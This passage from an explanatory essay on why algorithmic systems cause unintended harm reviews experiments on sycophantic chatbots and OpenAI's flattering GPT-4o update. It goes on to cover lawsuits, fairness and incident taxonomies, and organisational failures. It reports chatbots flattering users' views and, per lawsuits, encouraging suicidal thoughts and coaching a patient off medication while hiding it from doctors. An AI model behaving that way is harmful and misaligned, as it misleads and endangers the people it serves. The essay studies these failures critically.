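*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) also compared flattering chatbots with ones that challenged the user. In three experiments with 3,285 people, brief political conversations with flattering chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while conversations with challenging ones had the opposite effect. Participants considered the flattering chatbots unbiased.

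In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) compared a flattering chatbot with a neutral one and followed people for longer. They recruited 1,364 Americans for a three-week study. Those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it every other day, and a control group used none. At the end, people with the flattering chatbot were less satisfied with their real social lives than people with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations). Users of the flattering chatbot were also nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask friends and family. They did not spend less time with other people, and their intellectual humility did not change. The effects are small, and the researchers chose topics where uncritical support could do harm, such as ending a friendship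 or neglecting sleep.

The main evidence on the other side comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), which included decisions made without a chatbot. Its 1,510 participants each faced ten of 30 tasks, such as dividing money with a stranger or choosing investments. They said which way they were leaning, talked to a chatbot in some of the tasks, and then decided. An ordinary chatbot flattered them, and 62 per cent of the considerations it raised supported their leaning. Yet it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Of 249 experts surveyed, 82 per cent had predicted that it would push the choices further apart.

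Conlon and Schwardmann think that people learned something from the chatbot's facts and counterarguments, and discounted its flattery. When the researchers told the chatbot to help participants feel confident in the choice they were leaning towards, choices no longer converged, but they did not move apart either. Even biased advice can therefore be better than none, at least for decisions like how to divide three dollars with a stranger, where people have less reason to want reassurance than they do after a quarrel with a sister.

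### Do people prefer it?

| Study | What people compared with the flattering chatbot | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | One that disapproved of the user's actions | People rated their likelihood of using the flattering one again 13% higher |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | One neutral and one challenging chatbot | 54.6% of 500 people chose the flattering one |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | An ordinary chatbot, already flattering | People liked the extra flattery slightly less |

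*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), a fourth study, helps explain the pattern. In it, 200 people each discussed policy questions with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, a later OpenAI model. One version was told to put accuracy before agreement, two were told to flatter, and the ordinary version had no such instructions. On five-point scales, people rated the accuracy-first version 0.78 points lower for respect and 0.64 lower for satisfaction than the ordinary version. The two flattering versions scored no better than the ordinary one.

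People seem to prefer affirmation to neutrality or contradiction, but ordinary chatbots already provide about as much of it as people want. Ibrahim and colleagues found that those who chose the flattering chatbot did so mainly because they felt it understood them and was easy to talk to. They were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

This makes OpenAI's A/B result slightly puzzling, since the old version of GPT-4o was already flattering. The trial users may have liked other parts of the update, such as its better memory. OpenAI published no figures from the trial, so outsiders can't tell whether the flattery made users like the update or just didn't put them off.

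### The lawsuits

Families and users have sued OpenAI over deaths and delusions that they blame on ChatGPT. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued in August 2025. That November, two legal groups filed seven suits for six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. The groups allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o early despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and psychologically manipulative. OpenAI called the cases heartbreaking and said it was reviewing the filings.

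More suits followed in 2026. A Canadian mother alleges that ChatGPT encouraged her daughter's suicidal thoughts over 18 months, according to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* (2026). Dupré's *You Are Not Delusional... You Are Prophetic* (2026) describes a suit alleging that ChatGPT fed an Alabama woman's religious delusions before her suicide. In October, the parents of Bowen Wan alleged that GPT-4o drew up a 25-day plan for her to stop her epilepsy drug and told her to hide it from her doctors, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* (2026). Eight American states also sued that month, alleging that ChatGPT harms children and that OpenAI misleads their parents.

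These claims remain allegations. 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう, a Japanese site that tracks company misconduct, lists the Raine case, the seven suits and the states' suit as ongoing. According to Digitalic's *Sycophancy* (2026), a jury will consider chatbot flattery in the Raine case. Even a verdict against OpenAI might reveal little about the April update, which was in use for less than a week. The plaintiffs in the seven suits object to the original release of GPT-4o a year earlier.

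### New release rules and later models

In May 2025 OpenAI promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to the experts' impressions, sometimes let volunteers try an update first, and publish each update's known limitations. It also planned to let users choose among several personalities. This choice may not reduce flattery, since most people in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment chose the flattering chatbot when they had the option.

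The rollback did not end ordinary flattery. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that OpenAI returned to the November 2024 version of GPT-4o. Cheng and colleagues had taken the flattering advice for their experiments from that same version, simply by collecting replies in which it sided with people Reddit readers had judged to be in the wrong.

Later models have not clearly improved. Conlon and Schwardmann sent their opening questions to 102 other models from 17 companies, including those behind the leading chatbots of September 2026. They sent each question twice, as users leaning in opposite directions, so a model that ignored the leaning would agree with the user half the time on average. Every model agreed more often than that, and the rate shows no significant trend among models released since 2024.

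Naveed and Fain's tests of GPT-5.4-mini show that the result also depends on which kind of flattery one measures. Without special instructions, the model agreed with users' stated opinions 72 to 80 per cent of the time, where 50 would be neutral. It told both parties they were not at fault in 25 per cent of 1,591 conflicts, each described to it once from each side. When a simulated user kept pressing it to accept a wrong answer, its final answer was right on 60 per cent of questions.

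### Was there a fault?

The update met the measures that OpenAI used to approve it, but the updated model broke a rule the company had already written down. OpenAI's published Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy. If the approval measures had been the whole specification, the only fault would have been in the specification, as with the clinic's scheduler. Instead, in Avižienis and colleagues' terms, the reward signals had a fault because they favoured behaviour that the rule discouraged, and the release process had another because it lacked a test for that behaviour.

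Willison (2025), a software developer, called the incident "an AI personality bug" and compared OpenAI's second account to the report a company writes after a service breaks down. The account is as thorough as such a report, but OpenAI mentions no programming mistake. As far as the account shows, the training made high-scoring answers more likely, as engineers had set it up to do.

The update pleased its trial users, but OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to do more than please people. Its stated purpose was to help them "explore ideas, make decisions, or envision possibilities", and praise for every plan doesn't help anyone choose between plans.

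OpenAI did not intend the flattery but could have foreseen it. The company says it had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before the update. Naveed and Fain also cite research, presented at a 2024 conference, which found that human raters can favour answers that agree with them even when those answers are no more truthful.

The extra flattery was avoidable even by the strict test, because OpenAI already had the previous version and restored it within about a day. It is harder to say whether the ordinary flattery of current models is avoidable. Naveed and Fain's accuracy-first instructions raised the share of right answers under pressure from 60 to 82 per cent and left the model's general knowledge almost unchanged. When 198 other people used the four versions for feedback on emails they had written, the quality of the final emails did not detectably differ. If a comparable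 design only has to be equally accurate and useful, the accuracy-first version qualifies, and the flattery counts as a misfunction. If it must also please its users as much, the accuracy-first version does not qualify, although Naveed and Fain could not tell whether people disliked its disagreement or only its manner. A version that disagreed more warmly might meet both definitions.

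## How researchers explain the gap between purpose and effect

OpenAI traced its flattering update to a change in its reward signals and a test it had not run. Other researchers have looked for explanations that cover many products. Some focus on what designers ignore, others on whether the system ever worked, and others on how the organisation treats bad news. They also disagree about how much it matters that nobody wanted the harm.

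### What designers leave out

Programmers handle complicated problems by abstraction, which means describing a component by its inputs and outputs and ignoring everything else. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019), Selbst, boyd and colleagues argue that this habit misleads people who try to build fair algorithms, because fairness is a property of a whole court or employer, and the software is only one part of it. They describe five "traps" that result from this habit.

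| Trap | What designers fail to see |
|---|---|
| Framing | The whole system that is supposed to be fair, including the people who act on the output |
| Portability | A tool designed for one setting may mislead people or do harm in another |
| Formalism | Fairness also depends on procedure, context and political argument, so no formula captures all of it |
| Ripple effect | New technology changes how people behave and what they value |
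| Solutionism | The best answer may not involve technology |

The researchers' main example is a score that helps judges decide whom to release before trial. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the score recommends detaining 30 per cent of defendants in each of two groups. The judge follows every recommendation to detain, but also detains 5 per cent of those recommended for release in one group and 15 per cent in the other. The court then detains 33.5 per cent of the first group and 40.5 per cent of the second, a difference that testing only the software would not reveal.

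A risk score may also change how judges decide on sentences. It estimates whether someone will reoffend, which bears mainly on locking people up to prevent crime. Selbst and colleagues count at least seven reasons for punishment, including rehabilitation and retribution, and suspect that judges will give more weight to the one that has a score and less to the others.

A legal test can lose some of its content when it is turned into a formula. Programmers have turned the "80 per cent rule" in American employment law, which compares the rates at which an employer selects different groups, into a mathematical test of bias. In law, the rule is only a first step. The employer can answer that its selection method is necessary for the job, and the other side can then point to an equally effective, less discriminatory method that the employer refused to use. The ratio alone leaves out this last step,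 which is close to the test of avoidability.

Amsterdam's welfare model is a good test of these ideas because the city took such care to make it fair. The formalism and solutionism traps describe the city's dispute with the Participation Council well, since the council objected to profiling applicants at all. The traps are less useful for explaining why the model increased the number of investigations. The most likely cause was a badly set threshold, which a statistician could have corrected without settling any political question.

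Selbst and colleagues recommend analysing at least one social element together with the technical ones, since nobody can design for every social circumstance. Amsterdam had already done this by measuring its caseworkers' bias, but it still missed the bias against parents. Nothing in the recommendation would have led the city to check for it.

A more practical version of the idea comes from de Troya, Kernahan and colleagues (2025), in *Misabstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*. A misabstraction is a simplified description that omits something critical about a setting, and so causes trouble when people bring the result back into that setting. To find one, an analyst works through five points:

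1. the level concerned, which may be the algorithm, the people operating it, the organisation, or the laws and norms around it
2. what the description omits at that level
3. how the designers' understanding therefore differs from the users'
4. what the finished product cannot do as a result
5. the harm or friction that follows, perhaps at another level

They tried this on documents in which the Dutch employment agency UWV invited companies to build software for matching jobseekers with vacancies. The agency expected better matches but set no minimum standard for them. It let caseworkers send feedback on the matches but did not ask for software that would explain them. It specified no way for jobseekers to complain. The documents covered privacy law but not discrimination law.

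Nobody had built the software yet, so these are gaps in a document rather than observed harms. De Troya and colleagues acknowledge that the agency may already have had a complaints procedure. Their definition also depends heavily on which omissions count as "critical", which is obvious after a disaster, but an analyst who uses the method beforehand has to guess.

Robodebt fits the five points easily. Its critical omission was when people had earned their money. But the method mostly treats omissions as a failure to share knowledge, and Robodebt's officials had an analysis of the errors and had heard doubts from their own lawyers. De Troya and colleagues also say that people with the power to define a problem can impose their priorities on it. That describes Robodebt better, but a more complete specification would not solve that problem.

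### Systems that never worked

In 2022, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues objected that scholars, journalists and policymakers argue about whether AI systems are ethical before asking whether the systems work. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) has since brought their taxonomy of systems that do not work to policymakers by reproducing it.

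| Type of failure | Forms |
|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | Impossible in concept, or impossible in practice |
| Engineering failures | Faults of design or implementation, missing safety features |
| Failures after deployment | Lack of robustness, deliberate attacks, unanticipated interactions |
| Communication failures | Falsified, overstated or misrepresented capabilities |

Judging honesty from a photograph is impossible in concept if faces do not reveal honesty. Robodebt's task was impossible in practice, because no program can work out 26 fortnightly incomes from one annual total.

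People can easily neglect to ask whether a system works. *Seeing Like an Algorithmic Error* (Ananny, 2022) cites a review of more than 600 machine-learning tools for diagnosing COVID-19 or predicting its severity. The review found none of them clinically useful. Amsterdam worked for years to make Smart Check fair, then learned from the pilot that it picked out applications hardly better than caseworkers did.

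The health-care risk score is harder to classify. It worked as a cost forecast but had a design fault as a way to find the sickest patients. One could also call this a communication failure, because the maker sold a cost forecast to hospitals that wanted a measure of medical need. Whether the score works depends on whether it is judged against the sponsor's goal, the specification or the quantity that the code computes. The classification matters in practice because a design fault calls for a new target, while a communication failure might only call for an honest description of the product.

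### Kinds of harm

Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, started from the harm instead of the failure. They searched the computing literature and followed up its citations, and kept 172 of the 210 works they found. Sorting the harms described in these gave five categories:

- allocative harm, an unfair distribution of resources or opportunities
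- representational harm, a portrayal that ranks some people or groups below others
- quality-of-service harm, worse performance for some groups than for others
- interpersonal harm, such as harassment or stalking that technology makes easier
- social-system harm, such as deeper economic inequality

The health-care score caused allocative harm, because sick Black patients missed places in the programme. A team that checked only for quality-of-service harm could have approved the score, since it predicted cost about as accurately for Black patients as for white patients. Checking for all five categories of harm would have given the team a reason to ask who got the places.

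The list suits harms that follow existing inequalities, which much of the literature is about. It suits the Cruise crash less well, because the car would presumably have dragged anyone who ended up underneath it, and none of the five categories is simply physical injury. Shelby and colleagues tried out their draft on product managers, software engineers, policy researchers, ethicists and social scientists from their own networks. People harmed by an algorithm might have suggested other categories.

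A list of harms also doesn't show how they came about, and Raji and colleagues list failures without identifying who suffered. Researchers who study collections of real incidents have tried to connect the failures to the harms.

### What incident collections add

*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) built on Raji's taxonomy, which came from a review of 283 incidents. It covered 499 incidents involving generative AI, taken from two public databases whose entries people submit and review by hand. Two researchers recorded whom each incident harmed, how, and everything that had gone wrong. If a report did not reveal the outcome, they assumed the worst. For example, a chatbot had persuaded its user to have a dog put down, and they treated the decision as a mistake.

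Li and colleagues identified failures in how people used the systems 301 times, against 118 in development and testing, 112 in design and nine in release. Malicious use alone appeared in 198 incidents, many of them involving deepfakes, convincing fake images or recordings of real people. Most incidents harmed people who had not used the system. They conclude that those who choose to use generative AI bear little of the risk. Similarly, the poorer patients who waited until noon in the invented clinic had not chosen the scheduler.

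An earlier study of 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI had found the opposite, with most incidents harming the person using the system and few being malicious. Li and colleagues attribute this contrast to differences between generative and older AI. Some of the contrast could also come from the earlier study's method, because its researchers used language models to sort their reports.

Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, applied a similar approach to 1,331 incidents in which someone under 18 plausibly suffered harm or faced a credible risk of it. The most common specific harm was sexualisation (316 incidents), often through fake nude images. They classed 779 incidents as failures in how people deployed or governed a system, 297 as misuse, 196 as technical failures and 59 as privacy failures. Jiao and colleagues conclude that testing models is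 not enough to protect children, because most of the problems start outside the model.

| | Li and colleagues | Jiao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Generative AI | Any AI that affected children |
| Sources | Two databases that people review by hand | 86% from a monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental body, and 14% from the same two databases |
| Failures recorded per incident | All that applied | The most immediate one |
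| Incidents with malicious use | 40% | 17% |

The two figures for malicious use are not really comparable, given the rest of the table. Li and colleagues left out the OECD's monitor because it is compiled by software and uses a looser definition of an incident.

Jiao and colleagues' conclusion is plausible, but their counts support it less firmly than they appear to. When two coders compared their judgements on 150 incidents, their agreement about the type of failure was 0.67, where 1 is perfect. Researchers usually want more than 0.80 before drawing firm conclusions. The coders disagreed most over closely related categories, such as whether someone had broken a social norm or a regulation. Both count as deployment failures, so the total of 779 is probably more reliable than the counts for each category.

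The rule of recording only one failure causes more trouble. At a school near Baltimore, a weapons detector mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. Jiao and colleagues write that the software's mistake was ordinary and that the harm was severe because nobody had to confirm the alarm before police responded. Yet their rule classifies the incident as a technical failure. Leveson's objection to root causes applies here too, since the count depends on where the coder stops tracing causes. The incident records also omit the systems' benchmark scores, so Jiao and colleagues cannot use them to directly test the claim in their paper's title.

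Neither collection shows how often these systems cause harm, because nobody knows how many times people used them without harm. Both groups of researchers also warn that reporting is uneven. Deepfakes make news, while companies have little reason to publish the problems they find during design, and employees hide their unapproved use of AI. The databases define an incident as a single event, which suits harms such as car crashes. But the health-care score produced no event anyone could have reported, because a patient who missed a place would not have known that someone healthier had got it. Such a database would also miss the slight fall in satisfaction with real social life among users of a flattering chatbot.

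### Old errors in new organisations

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, argue that AI developers are repeating organisational errors that disaster investigators have described for decades. The title refers to AUC, a common measure of a model's accuracy, and echoes *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Ralph Nader's 1965 attack on carmakers who blamed crashes on drivers. Like Leveson, Kroll and colleagues treat safety as a property of the whole system. They list six "unlearned lessons".

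| Error | Earlier example | How it appears in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Underestimating risk | Engineers warned against launching the space shuttle Challenger in the cold, but could not stop the launch | Developers treat benchmark scores as proof of safety |
| Incentives that compete with safety | Business pressure led Boeing to suppress safety work on the 737 MAX | Safety reviewers cannot veto a release |
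| Permanent rush | The US Navy cut safety work from an overhaul of the submarine Scorpion, which later sank | Companies release test versions that others come to depend on |
| Suppressing bad news | A stress test at Silicon Valley Bank revealed a danger from rising interest rates, and the risk department changed the model's assumptions | Companies sideline research on harm |
| Assuming that safe parts make a safe system | Investigators of Chernobyl found no specific component that had failed | Developers rely on filters and certified models |
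| Pushing responsibility downwards | After a self-driving Uber killed someone in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver | A "human in the loop" takes the blame |

Appointing an official critic does not solve much, in their view. In experiments, people told to play devil's advocate had limited effect when the rest of the group could see that their dissent was insincere. Critics also need information, protection from retaliation and some power over the decision. The ChatGPT update supports this, since OpenAI's expert testers were sincerely uneasy but could not block the release.

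The habits of one organisation explain little about the health-care score, which Kroll and colleagues use as an example of poor risk perception. They write that its developers were concerned about bias but did not see that using cost as a proxy concealed it. Predicting cost was normal across the industry, so even a cautious, unhurried company could easily have made the same choice.

All six errors also come from organisations where something had already gone wrong. Many firms hurry and reward growth without causing a disaster, so we cannot tell from these cases how much each habit adds to the risk. Research on "high-reliability organisations", which run dangerous operations with few accidents, gives some basis for comparison. These organisations tend to value maintenance and investigate small irregularities before they become normal. But Kroll and colleagues caution that managers cannot install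 a safety culture like an operating system, so copying these habits may not produce the same safety record.

### Is a system's purpose what it does?

Most of these accounts assume that a system has a purpose and that the harm lies outside it. Stafford Beer, a British management theorist, rejected that assumption. He worked in cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves, and held that "the purpose of a system is what it does". He wanted people to look at a system's behaviour before accepting anyone's account of the good intentions behind it, and he saw no point in claiming that its purpose was something it constantly failed to do.

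In April 2025 the blogger Scott Alexander replied with a post called *Come On, Obviously The Purpose Of A System Is Not What It Does*. He pointed out that a hospital that cures two thirds of its cancer patients does not exist to cure only two thirds, and that an army in a long stalemate is not trying to achieve one. Systems face opponents, limits and trade-offs, so what they do always differs from what people want from them. Alexander thought the slogan mostly encourages people to see malice behind every bad result.

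Beer's defenders answered that the dictum is a rule of thumb, not a claim about anyone's motives. They apply it to systems that keep producing the same result while the people in charge know about it and do nothing to change it. On this reading, the cancer hospital is not a counterexample, because its doctors are trying to cure more patients but cannot. The rule is sensible but much weaker than the dictum, since nobody could tell from the dictum alone that it excludes the hospital.

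Cruise's pull-over rule shows why the exclusion matters. It once made a car drag a pedestrian along the road, to nobody's benefit, and we would learn nothing by calling that the rule's purpose. Robodebt supports Beer's dictum much better, because the false debts continued for years after the first warnings and helped the scheme towards its target. But the Royal Commission did not conclude that officials had intended the false debts, and courts and inquiries need to be able to distinguish intended effects from unintended ones. The dictum is more useful as a rule of evidence. If a side-effect is well known, lasting and profitable, the people in charge have probably decided to accept it.

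### What "unintended" still means

In *Unintended by Design* (2020), Nassim Parvin and Anne Pollock argue that people use the phrase "unintended consequences" to dismiss ethical and political concerns about technology. The phrase makes harm sound like bad luck, even though somebody decided which effects to investigate and which to treat as unknowable. They trace the idea to Merton, but his word, "unanticipated", at least prompts readers to ask whether anyone tried to anticipate the effects.

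Lerman's theory of functional misalignment treats the harms of social media as unintended, which may well be right for Facebook's ranking change in January 2018. After Facebook's own researchers warned about outrage, the harms were still unintended in the sense that the company wasn't aiming for them, but people at the company now knew about them.

Still, the word marks a difference that we would need to describe anyway. In the Flash Crash, the fund company's selling probably hurt the company itself, whereas Sarao set out to mislead other traders. Both may have contributed to the fall in prices, but the remedies are different. The fund company needed a better rule and had good reason to adopt one. Sarao's program was doing what he wanted, so only supervision or punishment would have stopped him.

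Calling a harm "unintended" becomes an excuse when people don't go on to ask whether anyone foresaw it or accepted it on other people's behalf.

### Naming the error

When the pandemic moved teaching online in 2020, the University of Southern California used software that watched students through their cameras during exams and flagged possible cheating. Ananny sat on a task force that examined whether the software treated students of colour differently. It made more errors in detecting dark-skinned students' faces. The vendor suggested that these students shine a light on their faces and keep their heads still. It also promised an update, but would not let the university have the improvement independently checked.

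The task force could have located the error in several places, and each implied a different remedy.

| Where the error lies | Remedy | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| The student's lighting | A lamp and a still head | Students with dark skin |
| The face detector | More data and an update | The vendor |
| The assumption that students have a quiet room | A different place or way to take the exam | The university |
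| How teachers interpret the flags | Training about bias | Teachers and the university |
| Large classes that depend on supervised exams | Smaller classes or an honour code | The university's leaders |

The university stopped using the product in January 2021. Ananny thinks this was right but too narrow, because the main argument was that the software was unreliable. A vendor can answer that by making its face detector equally accurate for everyone, and the university could then resume watching students in their bedrooms. The university also kept its large classes and its plagiarism-detection software. This is one participant's account of one committee, which found no evidence that the software had harmed anyone, but it shows how the way a problem is described can determine who has to fix it.

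Ananny wants people to treat more of these errors as public problems, especially where those affected cannot opt out, as with students who wanted to sit the exam. But a wider view is not always better. In another of his examples, the airline TUI's software classed women registered as "Miss" as children, and so assumed that they weighed about 77 pounds instead of 152. Ananny asks what other assumptions about gender such software contains. The question is fair, but the airline needed the correct weight before the next take-off, and a narrow correction was enough for that.

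The argument over the health-care score was also about where the error lay. By defending the model as designed to predict cost, UnitedHealth left hospitals to deal with the difference between cost and need. Obermeyer and colleagues attributed the error to the choice of cost as the target, which the maker could change.
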